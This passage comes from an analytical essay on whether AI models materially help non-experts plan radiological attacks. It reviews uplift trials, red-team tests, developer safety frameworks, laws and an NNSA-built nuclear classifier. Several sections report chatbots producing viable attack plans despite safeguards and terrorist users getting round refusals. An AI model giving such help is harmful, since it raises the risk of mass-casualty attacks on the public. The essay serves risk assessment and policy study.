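
The technical experts preferred plans that people had written with the model from the start. People who began without it may have kept some of their original technical mistakes. The operational experts preferred the revised plans, perhaps because the people who wrote them had four more hours to think about practical problems. These explanations are guesses, but the experts' disagreement suggests that neither way of using a model is clearly more dangerous.

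Amazon's threshold concerns a model that enables non-experts to "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon. The researchers took "reliably" to mean more successfully than past plotters, so a set of plans that would fail about three times in four counts as reliable. This is a cautious choice for a company deciding whether to add safeguards, but most people would expect "reliable" to mean a higher success rate.

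### Better plans and the binding barrier

The graders scored each step as if all the earlier ones had succeeded. This is right for the product model, which needs a separate probability for each step. But it also means that an AI model can show material uplift by improving a step that few attackers would reach.

The rule that an improvement must be at least 10 percentage points adds to this problem. It favours steps that already have a moderate chance of success over those where success is rare. The invented figures from the earlier worked example show how misleading this could be:

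| Change with AI | Meets the 10-point rule? | Chance of the whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.36% |
| Handling and dispersing each rise from 60% to 70% | Yes | 0.49% |
| Obtaining rises from 2% to 6% | No | 1.08% |

If AI tripled the chance of obtaining a source, it would triple the chance of the whole attack. This improvement would not count under the rule because it is only four percentage points. The gains at the other two steps would count, even though they raise the chance of the whole attack by less. A study using this rule could therefore find material uplift when AI has not eased the binding barrier, and could miss a change that mattered more.

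The graders' estimates for the whole plan partly avoid this problem, since the graders had to consider every step. Comparing those estimates between people with and without the model would be a better guide to the overall risk than a gain at any one step, though it would still depend on how realistically the graders judged the difficulty of getting a radioactive source.

### From a plan to an attack

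No one carried out any of the plans, so the experts' ratings are projections, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. They say that researchers need better substitutes for real attempts. In biology, researchers can give people harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills. A radiological equivalent could test how people handle inert objects, but it would be much harder to imitate the difficulty of getting a guarded source.

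Two biology trials from 2026, which Gupta and colleagues include in their review of earlier work, suggest that AI can help novices much more with work on a computer than with work in a laboratory. Arora and colleagues found that AI made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks. Hong and colleagues had 153 novices work in a real laboratory and found that AI did not significantly improve results on their main measure, although it gave a modest benefit at intermediate stages. The contrast is only suggestive, because the tasks were different and the models are now more than a year old. A radiological weapon also requires less laboratory skill than a biological one. Still, the trials give reason not to assume that a better plan leads to a similarly better result.

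The time limit could also have exaggerated the model's benefit, because participants had six hours while a real attacker might have weeks or months. To allow for this, the researchers told graders not to penalise brief notes when the participant could probably have added the details. That helps with missing detail, but not with anything the participant hadn't found or understood.

Whether more time would close the gap depends on how the model helped. If it mainly found information faster, people with a search engine could catch up by reading longer. If it corrected mistakes people hadn't noticed, more reading might not be enough, as Barot's case suggests. A study that gave people several weeks, with or without a model, could test this, though those with the model would also have more time to improve their plans.

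A model that only saved time could still make a plot harder to detect or lead more people to attempt one. The study measured the quality of plans after a fixed time, so it can't show how much either effect matters.

The participants also differed from real attackers in motivation. They were volunteers playing a role and faced no consequences for a poor plan. A determined attacker might search harder, which would raise the baseline, and might also question the model more persistently, which would raise the result with AI. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

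### The retest, and who ran the study

After finding the radiological uplift, the developers trained the model on examples meant to stop it from giving such help and updated the system that filters its conversations. Gupta and colleagues report that the changed model no longer exceeded their thresholds when retested. They give no scores or group sizes for the retest, so the strength of this result is hard to judge.

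The retest may help estimate the missing baseline. If the changed model gave little useful help, plans written with it should have been about as good as plans written with a search engine. If those plans also fell below the 7% threshold for delivery, the original model's uplift may have been as large as 16 percentage points. But the researchers could mean only that the new plans no longer met the standard for material uplift, in which case the retest is little help in estimating the baseline.

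Amazon was almost certainly assessing its own product, since its employees worked on the study and the developers could retrain the model. A company in that position would normally prefer to find no uplift, which makes the radiological finding somewhat more believable. That preference is also a reason for more caution about the retest, which allowed the company to treat the problem as solved. Nemesys Insights brought outside expertise on weapons and terrorism, but its specialists were co-authors, not independent reviewers.

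No other team appears to have repeated the radiological part. A repeat with a different model and new graders would be useful, especially if it reported separate scores for obtaining, handling and dispersing. For now, it is reasonable to believe that the model improved the written plans, but it is much less clear how much it would have changed the chance of an attack.

### OpenAI's tests of o1

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (December 2024) had already described radiological tests, but they did not measure uplift. Nine radiological and nuclear specialists who had worked in industry or government first passed a quiz on OpenAI's risk levels. They then questioned a version of o1 that had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests, and rated how far it could help someone create a radiological or nuclear weapon.

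The final ratings for the specialists' 42 conversations were 32 Low risk and 10 Medium, on a scale that also included High and Critical. The specialists initially rated four conversations High, but other experts reviewed these and lowered the ratings. OpenAI required a second review only for initial ratings of High or above, so the procedure could correct ratings that were too high but not ones that were too low.

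The tests had no comparison group. A specialist could say that an answer looked useful, but nobody checked whether a non-expert would have done worse with a search engine. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a blog post about the tests of an earlier version, o1-preview, argues that a model that helps trained experts may not help a novice, who would need more coaching and troubleshooting.

OpenAI also gave the model 87 multiple-choice questions that called for expert or tacit knowledge. A nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote them, and they covered nine topics, including radiological exposure and ways of acquiring material. The released version of o1 answered 70% correctly. OpenAI gave no score for human experts on these questions, so it is hard to say whether 70% is impressive. On a similar biology test, the median expert scored 57%. Choosing the right answer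 from a list is also easier than noticing what is wrong with a plan.

On a broader set of 222 questions about nuclear engineering, o1 did 20% better than GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. This shows that models' knowledge of the field was improving quickly in 2024, but not that the improvement made a difference to anyone trying to build a weapon.

OpenAI concluded that the released version of o1 could not meaningfully help anyone develop a radiological or nuclear weapon. That version refused all the requests that had led to Medium or High ratings. OpenAI said that it had used no classified information, which limited its testing, and that a full assessment would require working with the US Department of Energy.

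These tests are now mainly of historical interest because models have improved so much since 2024. They also gave radiological and nuclear weapons a single rating. The barriers to the two are very different, so a Low rating for the pair could hide a higher risk from radiological weapons. Gupta and colleagues separated them and found uplift for only one, which is a good reason not to combine them.

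### What other developers have published

Gupta and colleagues describe a controlled trial that Anthropic ran in 2024 as a mixed CBRN trial with 30 experts that found no significant uplift. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* describes what seems to be the same trial, but says that participants answered questions about biology. People using the model without safeguards were slightly more accurate than people using Google and took less time, while people using the version with safeguards did no better than the Google group. If this is the same trial, it is not evidence about radiological weapons.

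Controlled trials with human participants were still rare a year later. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, reports such a trial only for Anthropic. That trial concerned biological weapons, and its groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days on a plan. Each radiological group in Gupta's study was at least three times as large.

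Anthropic runs no radiological or nuclear tests of its own, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February. It leaves that testing to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which has assessed its models under a formal partnership since February 2024. To protect sensitive information, the agency gives Anthropic only overall scores and guidance, and Anthropic doesn't publish the results.

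This arrangement solves the problem that OpenAI described, because NNSA's specialists can use knowledge that a private company lacks. But outsiders cannot check how the agency chose its baseline, whether it tested non-experts, or whether it treated radiological and nuclear weapons separately. An unpublished result could also mean either that the model gave no useful help or that it gave enough to make the details sensitive.

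Reports on more recent models have added little to the public record. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, has sections on chemical and biological tests but none on radiological ones. The company judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. That judgement may not hold for radiological weapons, since Gupta and colleagues found that one model's uplift differed between weapon types even when graders rated its answers equally expert.

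## How strong is the case that AI adds little?

The case that AI adds little is strong for a lone non-expert who has no radioactive source. It is weaker for an organised group, and weakest for someone who already has material. The argument has three premises:

1. The information needed for a radiological weapon is already public.
2. The binding barriers are physical, especially the difficulty of getting a strong source.
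3. AI supplies only information.

If all three are true, AI can improve only the part of a plot that was never the main problem.

Sceptical analysts usually rely on only some of these premises. Nicolò Miotto relied on the physical barrier in the European Leadership Network's *The potential terrorist use of large language models* (April 2024). He thought language models were more likely to help terrorists with chemical and biological weapons, because nuclear technology is complex and radiological material is hard to acquire. Models were much weaker then, and he warned that they were developing too fast for an up-to-date assessment.

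Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, expects AI mainly to improve ordinary attacks. In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, published in September 2026, he points out that terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives. He also writes that no radiological terrorist attack has yet occurred, which conflicts with the three uses in the POICN database unless he means only attacks with serious effects. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, gives a reason to expect terrorists to keep using guns and bombs. It reports that these accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade and that groups often prefer such methods because they are dependable.

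Miotto compares types of weapon, and Brobst considers which attacks are most likely. Neither claims that AI can't help with a radiological weapon, and both could be right even if AI made radiological attacks somewhat easier.

### Public information can still be hard to use

The premise that the information is already public is largely true, since governments and academics have long discussed dirty bombs openly. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, accepts that AI can give an attacker more information faster but doubts that it will make attacks more successful. He told the German broadcaster DW, in *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), that an attack's success depends on many things besides AI.

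The best objection to the claim that AI adds little is that a non-expert still has to find, combine and check the right information. Miotto and Brobst accept much of this. Miotto wrote that language models can convey public information that is otherwise hard to find. Brobst argues that people are more likely to use information that is easier to access, even when it is available elsewhere.

Brobst supports this by comparing the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, with the Boston Marathon bombing, which by his count killed five. He attributes much of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics. Both sets of attackers had used published material, so public information had not made them equally capable. But the Oklahoma City attackers also had military training, which a chatbot may not be able to replace.

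In a covert test described in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), investigators got viable attack plans from each of the four most used chatbots, though none of the plans involved a radiological weapon. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the chatbots combined it within hours instead of weeks or months.

Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports the companies' reply that GAO had no control group to show what a search engine would have provided, which is a fair objection. GAO also ran its experiment only once with each chatbot, so the time saved is a judgement rather than a measured difference. GAO needed its own research, surveillance and interviews with experts to confirm that the plans were viable, and a non-expert would find it much harder to check a plan that way.

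Gupta's study did have a control group, whose members could all search the internet, and the radiological plans still improved with AI. This is good evidence that information can be public without being usable. A sceptic can reply that six hours is too short a test, and that a determined plotter without AI would eventually catch up. Adam Hadley, who directs the monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism, concedes in the DW article that a determined person will eventually find most information. He worries more about conversation with AI, which he compares to having a coach instead of a manual.

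His own organisation's test doesn't settle the matter. Its researchers sent more than 2,300 requests to 27 models and judged 32% of the answers usable, but that figure doesn't show how much further anyone got with the models than they would have with a search engine.

The information premise therefore gives little reason to dismiss AI's help with planning. It gives more reason to doubt that faster research would decide whether a radiological plot succeeds, because someone who saves three weeks of reading still fails if they can't get a radioactive source.

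### A small absolute risk can still grow

The strongest part of the sceptical case is its premise about physical barriers. Bajema and Zarka note that the core barriers to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons are sometimes practical or political, such as acquiring rare materials or recruiting experts. In those cases, a better technical answer may help only marginally. Having to obtain a radioactive source from someone else's custody is clearly a practical barrier.

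But the relative increase in risk can be large even when the absolute risk is capped. In the earlier worked example, the chance of success rose from 0.36% to 2% when every step except obtaining a source became certain. Whether that increase counts as "little" depends on how many people try and how much damage a success would do.

If ten such attempts took place in a decade, the expected number of successful attacks would rise from 0.036 to 0.2. If each did the $24 billion of damage that Sandia's researchers estimated for their smaller device, the expected loss would rise from about $0.9 billion to $4.8 billion. The number of attempts is invented, and no one expects AI to make the other steps certain, so a real increase would probably be much smaller. But a government might reasonably spend money to prevent an increase even if nearly every plot would still fail.

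A sceptic could answer that the gate model is closer to the truth, so AI's help with the other steps would add nothing. That is plausible for a well-organised group that steals a source, but much less plausible for an insider or someone who finds a lost source.

The barrier also isn't purely physical. Bajema and Zarka, despite their scepticism, list persuasive phishing messages and false credentials among the ways generative AI could help someone acquire what they need. Where people control access to a radioactive source, AI might therefore affect the step that the sceptical argument assumes it can't.

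### Few people may want the weapon

Some sceptics put more weight on intent than on physical barriers. Bajema and Zarka call intent the "linchpin". They note that information about causing harm with biological weapons has become easier to find over three decades, yet few non-state actors have moved from interest to action. The specialists they interviewed also complained that risk analysts expect attackers to be too original, when attackers mostly stick with methods they know.

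Klempner (2026) takes the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, arguing that a lack of capability has limited mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation has, because causing mass harm requires special knowledge that wanting to cause it does not.

The disagreement is partly about which people to count. Among those who already want to kill large numbers of people, a lack of capability may well be the main obstacle. But perhaps few of them want to use radioactive material. The record fits both claims, since there were few radiological plots and most of them failed.

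If intent is scarce, AI could even make radiological plots rarer. If AI improves conventional attacks more than radiological ones, as Brobst's argument suggests, a group comparing the two would find the conventional attack more attractive. Fewer people might then attempt a dirty bomb, although the total harm from terrorism could still rise. This would not apply to a group that wanted the fear and contamination that radioactive material causes.

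### When information is what is missing

The claim that AI supplies only information is the weakest premise, because AI agents could already do some of the work of an accomplice.

Bajema and Zarka think AI can affect weapons development directly where the relevant facts exist as data or where machines can automate a manual process. They think it can also do so indirectly, through technologies that connect computers to the physical world, such as drones and 3D printers. These effects could matter for planning, designing or delivering a radiological weapon, but none of them produces a strong radioactive source. Even an AI that can take actions therefore leaves the main barrier, getting such a source, largely in place.

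Information alone can matter a lot when someone already has the weapon or material. Brobst imagines militants who capture a weapon that none of them can operate, and use AI to find and translate the manual. The radiological equivalent would be a group that came across a strong radioactive source without recognising it, as may have happened to Islamic State in Mosul. Such a group would already have the source, so ignorance may be the main remaining barrier.

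Bajema and Zarka also argue that a model is only as good as its data, and that good data on weapons is often scarce, proprietary or classified. This is a serious problem for someone trying to design a nuclear weapon, but it seems less serious for advice on radiation, a standard subject in medicine and industry. Graders in Gupta's study rated the model's help as expert-level far more often for radiological plans than for biological ones.

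### Why did the radiological plans improve?

Gupta's result seems surprising given Miotto's forecast. A radiological weapon requires less technical knowledge than the other types, yet it was the only one for which the model provided material uplift.

Part of the puzzle comes from confusing how much knowledge a task requires with how much a person gains. A little good advice may supply most of what is missing when a task requires little knowledge, but it may hardly change the result when the task requires years of laboratory practice. The test also doesn't refute Miotto, because he was concerned with terrorists' real capabilities and the graders saw only written plans.

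There are at least three possible explanations for the result. They are compatible, but they predict different things:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The task is simple enough for better planning to show up in the grades | Technical experts should rate radiological plans well above chemical and biological ones, and the other types should catch up if models become better at coaching laboratory work |
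| Non-experts start with the same common errors about radiation | Plans written without the model should share a few mistakes, and a short, accurate briefing should provide much of the same benefit |
| The grades reflect the quality of the plan and not the difficulty of getting a source | Gains should be mostly in accuracy and completeness, and specialists in source security should give the same plans a much lower chance |

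Gupta and colleagues did not test these explanations, but their graders' estimates offer some clues. The next table gives the average chance of delivery for all plans written or revised with the model:

| Type of weapon | Technical experts | Operational experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 11% | 23% |
| Biological | 7% | 25% |
| Radiological | 23% | 25% |

The technical experts thought the radiological plans were at least twice as likely to succeed as the others. This fits the simple-task explanation, because these experts were judging the science. The estimates don't prove it, though, because they cover only plans that had the model's help, and an easy task could get high scores with or without AI.

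The operational experts, who judged the practical side of each plot, rated the three types almost the same. If they had thought a guarded source was exceptionally hard to get, they should have rated the radiological plans lower. Instead, they rated those plans slightly higher than the chemical ones, which supports the idea that the grades didn't fully reflect the hardest step.

There is also some support for the common-errors explanation. The technical experts preferred plans written with the model from the start only in the radiological part, where the gap was 11 percentage points. For every other type of weapon, including nuclear, the gap was no more than one point. This would make sense if early mistakes about radiation were especially common and survived revision. However, different people wrote the two sets of plans, so some of the gap could be due to chance.

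Sample size doesn't explain why only the radiological plans passed. The model-first group had 35 people for the radiological part and 45 to 49 for each of the others, and a real effect is harder to detect in a smaller group. The radiological effect was therefore probably larger or more consistent than the others, unless it arose by chance.

The most likely explanation is that the task was simple and the grades missed the hardest step. The model seems to have improved the parts of a plan that experts can judge on paper, and a radiological plan has fewer difficult laboratory steps to lower its score. Researchers could check this by publishing the scores for each step and adding a group that receives a short briefing instead of a model. If the briefing worked almost as well, AI's contribution would be real but easy to replace. A large improvement in the scores for obtaining a source would be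 much stronger evidence against the sceptics, particularly if source-security specialists agreed with those scores.

### How a terrorist group used chatbots

Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has provided unusually direct evidence of how terrorists use AI. She interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist movement, including people from its Islamic State-aligned faction, ISWAP. Her study, published in July 2026, draws on 57 face-to-face interviews (HSToday, *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*), which she held in the summer of 2025 and early 2026 (Juelich 2026, *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*).

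The former members said that both main factions had used chatbots to plan attacks, solve problems with weapons and review operations. Foreign jihadists had trained selected commanders, and 30 to 50 people reportedly attended one session. The factions also set up special units to question the chatbots. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves, so they sent their questions to a commander or the unit and received answers.

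Boko Haram's factions had trained people ask the chatbots questions and fighters with weapons experience use the advice. This weakens the sceptics' argument that people who need a chatbot's answers can't act on them, though a lone non-expert has neither kind of help. The chatbots' refusals also didn't reliably stop the groups. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich as writing that users had got round "some safeguards".

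The interviews support the sceptics on another point. Some former Boko Haram members were open to mass-casualty weapons, but the group's use of AI remained conventional. It had access to several leading chatbots, outside training and a willingness to kill, yet the published accounts show no sign that it used AI to pursue a radiological weapon, as Brobst's argument would lead us to expect. However, this is evidence about only one movement, and Boko Haram already had weapons for the war it was fighting.

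Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and she does not claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Her interviewees described benefits, including more powerful explosives, but they may have given AI too much credit. One said that after 60 of 200 fighters died in an attack, the group learned from AI to send smaller units. Commanders might have learned this from the losses alone. Some of the improvement could also have come from the foreign trainers.

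*How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (Washington Examiner, 2026) quotes a former fighter who told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." If he was right, AI could be especially useful for handling a strong radioactive source, where a mistake can be fatal. But trusting AI as much as he did would also be particularly dangerous in that work, because a mistake with radiation can go unnoticed until it is too late.

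Evidence that more terrorists use AI does not by itself show uplift. As chatbots become ordinary tools, plotters will use them just as they use phones and search engines. If half of all plotters used a chatbot that gave them no advantage, half of all plots would still "involve AI". Dass similarly expects, in the DW article, many more attacks that involve AI but not necessarily more attacks overall.

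### How AI could hinder an attacker

AI could also make a radiological plot more likely to fail. Bajema and Zarka warn that its advice may be wrong and that a non-expert may not notice. Models have improved since that 2025 warning, but users who have come to trust the answers may be less likely to catch a rare mistake. Good advice could also stop a plot, as it might have done in Barot's case.

A failed missile project shows that access to a leading model doesn't guarantee success. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen had tried to use its model to build missiles and failed, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). ABC News doesn't explain why they failed, so the cause could have been bad advice, refusals, a lack of parts or something else.

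The case also shows that a company can discover what its users are attempting. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) is part of a series of misuse reports that the company had been publishing for two years. A conversation may reveal more than a search history because users often explain what they want and what has gone wrong, and a long plot would produce many such conversations.

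Suppose each conversation had an independent 1% chance of leading the provider to alert the police. After 19 conversations, the average number per plan in Gupta's study, the chance of at least one alert would be

1 − 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 17%

If a provider had a 1% chance of detecting a user's purpose in each conversation, its chance of detecting it at least once in 100 conversations would be about 63%. The 1% figure is invented, and the chances wouldn't be independent, because someone who disguises their purpose well once will probably do it again. A model running on the user's own computer would send nothing to a provider.

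Chat records are often useful only after an attack. Investigators learned from logs that the man behind the Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives and evading the police, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Raw Story reports that one chatbot in GAO's test locked the GAO investigators' account only after giving them the information. A radiological plot would probably take longer than a conventional one, so a provider would have more time to notice it, but that would help only if someone reviewed the warning and acted on it.

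Chatbots may also remove the traces plotters leave when they seek help from other people. Miotto points out that online activity can expose plotters to the police, but that language models reduce their need for middlemen and online groups. Dass has seen some lone attackers turn to chatbots for support they would once have sought from planners abroad. A plotter who replaces those contacts with a chatbot avoids the risk that they will betray him, as happened to Crawford and Feight, but takes on the risk that the chatbot's company will notice. Which risk is greater probably depends on the chatbot and how carefully the plotter uses it.

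Governments are also using AI against terrorist groups, as Byman, Bacon and Juelich (2026) discuss in *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence*. There appears to be no public measurement of how much AI helps to find stolen radioactive sources. Physical constraints limit what AI can do for defenders as well as attackers. AI might help officials sort alarms or notice suspicious orders, but it can't register radiation where there is no detector.

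## Do the safeguards in place match where the barriers lie?

The safeguards only partly match the barriers. AI companies can restrict advice on planning, handling and dispersal, but regulators and licence holders protect the radioactive sources, which are the hardest thing for most attackers to get. Each large AI developer also publishes a safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has one. Some of these frameworks treat chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons alike, while others give radiological weapons a lower priority or leave them out.

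### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from its "tracked" categories to its "research" categories. OpenAI tests each new frontier model for tracked capabilities, and it must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model that crosses a set threshold. For research categories, it commits only to studying the threat, developing better tests and sharing summaries where feasible.

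OpenAI tracks a risk if it meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable way for frontier AI to lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach OpenAI's bar, which is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** the same attacker could not have done it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
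- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can prevent it.

OpenAI does not say which of these criteria a radiological weapon fails, but severity is the most likely. Sandia estimates that a large device would cause $30 billion in damage, well short of "hundreds of billions", and 1,500 deaths, short of "thousands". The real figures could be higher, but a single dirty bomb would probably not reach the threshold.

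The "net new" criterion is harder to judge. A capable group could have built a dirty bomb in 2021, so the weapon is not new, but the criterion also covers who can build one, and a non-expert who succeeded only because of AI would count. Measurability is also a problem because nobody can safely test a whole attack, though the same is true of biological weapons, which OpenAI tracks. A dirty bomb probably meets the other two criteria, since AI could conceivably help and an evacuation would begin at once.

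Most of OpenAI's stated reasons concern nuclear weapons. It says that building one takes classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment, and that a company cannot fully study the problem without access to secrets. A dirty bomb requires neither fissile material nor classified knowledge. The only reason that applies to radiological weapons is that nuclear risks are probably much more severe, so OpenAI will research them first. That ranking is sensible as a measure of harm, but it doesn't account for how much AI helps with each weapon. When Gupta and colleagues later measured this for one model, they found material uplift for radiological plans and none for nuclear ones.

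The change removed a threshold that a model would have to stay below, or have safeguards for, before release. Users are still not allowed to ask for help with a dirty bomb, and OpenAI says that it still builds safeguards against high-risk requests about making weapons and checks how well its models refuse them.

### Anthropic's narrower list

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Its earlier threshold applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds in "obtaining, producing, or deploying CBRN weapons" (Anthropic, 2025). In February 2026 the company replaced the policy with what it calls a comprehensive rewrite (Anthropic, 2026). The weapons thresholds in version 3.4, which took effect in July, name only chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026).

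Anthropic has not said why it dropped radiological weapons, but its *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, gives general criteria for choosing which threats to prioritise. The company looks for threats that combine high potential damage with high likelihood, and in which AI has a clear role beyond what other technology already makes possible. It ranks a type of attack lower if past cases have been few or have done less harm, unless it sees a particular reason to think that AI will change this.

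Radiological attacks have been rare and less damaging, so they would rank low by this rule. This may be why the policy omits them, though the *Risk Report* does not mention them in this context, and the company may have had other reasons.

The exception for AI matters more than the rule, because a record of few attacks is reassuring only if whatever kept them rare is still there. The record remains a good guide if most plotters failed because they could not get a source and AI does not change that. It is a much worse guide if they failed because they planned badly, since AI may help with planning. The uplift that Gupta and colleagues found is a reason to reconsider the exception, although they measured it in written plans. Their paper appeared five days after version 3.4 took effect, so the policy probably does not account for it.

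Anthropic also gives more weight to threats that offer little early warning, because prevention is the only good defence against them. This too would make radiological weapons a lower priority. The authorities search hard for a missing high-activity source, so they may learn of a theft before an attack. Someone working with biological material may give no such warning.

### Google and Amazon

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its main threshold applies when a model gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The additional harm is measured against a world without generative AI, which avoids the problem of judging each model only against the previous one.

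In April 2026 Google added a lower tier for models that create a material risk of CBRN attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". A dirty bomb fits that description better than it fits any of the higher thresholds. But Google gives no number of deaths or amount of damage for either tier, so outsiders cannot tell where it would place a given attack. The lower tier also requires less before a model is released. Google has to judge that the remaining risk is acceptable, but it does not have to write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough.

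Amazon puts all four weapon types under one threshold and gives them equal priority, so the radiological result alone was enough for the developers to retrain their model and update its filters. The same result would not cross any weapons threshold in Anthropic's current policy. At OpenAI, it could lead to stronger safeguards, in consultation with the US government, but the framework sets no radiological level at which those safeguards are required for release.

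Neither approach is clearly wrong. A pandemic could kill far more people than a dirty bomb, and a company that concentrates on the worst outcomes can do more about them. But if it leaves a weapon out of its tests, it will not learn whether its models have begun to help with that weapon.

### Legal duties

The law covers much smaller harms than the companies' voluntary frameworks do. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Its definition of such a risk includes a model giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a radiological weapon. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet this and other laws, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses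 from a single incident.

A dirty bomb could easily exceed that. The smaller of Sandia's two devices was estimated to cause $24 billion in damage and about 800 deaths from the evacuation. Some of this might not count, because the $24 billion includes wider economic losses and a court might not attribute every evacuation death to the weapon. Even so, such an attack is large enough to fall under OpenAI's legal framework, though it is probably too small for its voluntary one.

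SB 53 also excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model, so the dispute about baselines becomes a legal one. A company could argue that all of its model's output about dirty bombs is already published. That defence would be good for general facts but weaker for a conversation in which the model finds and corrects mistakes in a particular plan.

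In the European Union, companies can show that they meet the AI Act's rules for the most capable models by signing a voluntary code of practice. The code lists CBRN attacks and accidents as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess. This risk includes lowering the barriers to acquiring weapons or materials, as well as to designing and using them, so it covers help with obtaining a radioactive source.

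These duties have so far produced little that is specific to radiological weapons. The upper two of OpenAI's three CBRN tiers refer only to biological and chemical threats, and OpenAI says it mainly builds safeguards against those. For nuclear and radiological threats, it repeats its reasons from 2025 almost word for word and promises more research. Anthropic says its separate framework for SB 53 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The company praised the law for letting developers choose how to implement their safety measures. A developer can therefore comply by honestly describing a modest approach to radiological risk.

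| Framework | Radiological weapons | Harm that counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, voluntary | Research category, no threshold | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, legal | Covered, but no specific tier | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion |
| Anthropic, voluntary | Not named in the thresholds | The most severe harms, such as existential threats |
| Anthropic, legal | Covered | Catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it |
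| Google | Covered | "Severe", with a lower tier for "significant" harm |
| Amazon | Covered | No figure; a non-expert can reliably produce and deploy a weapon |

### The nuclear classifier

The best-known technical safeguard in this area is a classifier, an AI system that sorts content automatically. Anthropic announced it in August 2025 after developing it with NNSA and the US Department of Energy's national laboratories. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude, Anthropic's model, in a secure environment, then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA prepared the list at a secrecy level that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it.

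Anthropic could not show NNSA its users' conversations, and NNSA could not share everything it knew with Anthropic, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations. Anthropic generated hundreds of test prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic reports that in this preliminary test the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

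Those three figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the test prompts were worrying. In real use almost none are, so false alarms matter much more. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would catch nine or ten dangerous ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. These numbers are invented, but a test with no false alarms among, say, 100 harmless prompts could not rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%, or even 3%.

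The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real conversations, for instance by flagging people who were only discussing news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own staff, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but those prompts were deliberately worrying, and a real plotter would have reason to be less obvious.

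Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, questioned the basis of the project in *Wired* in October 2025. She argued that if Claude had not been trained on sensitive nuclear material, its failure to give dangerous answers would not show that NNSA's questions were thorough, because it might have had nothing to reveal. She considered such an inconclusive result, combined with common nuclear knowledge, an insufficient basis for a classifier. The strength of her objection depends on how much of the list came from NNSA's own expertise and how much from testing Claude, which neither NNSA nor Anthropic has published.

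Anthropic's announcement refers throughout to nuclear weapons, and nothing in it indicates that the classifier also covers radiological weapons. The classifier could be extended, but this would take more than adding a label, because doctors, engineers and safety officers ask legitimate questions about strong radioactive sources every day. A filter broad enough to catch most dangerous conversations about these sources might therefore interrupt a lot of ordinary work.

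Radiological weapons, however, involve fewer secrets. Much of the relevant knowledge is public and a model has probably learned it, so Khlaaf's objection is weaker for them. Companies also have less reason to wait for the government. Amazon and Nemesys Insights, for example, ran their radiological test with students and outside specialists, and published it.

### What became of the partnership

The partnership with NNSA has been in doubt since 27 February 2026, when President Trump ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its limits on the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Agencies had six months to phase the technology out. An NNSA spokesperson said in March that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic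 feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

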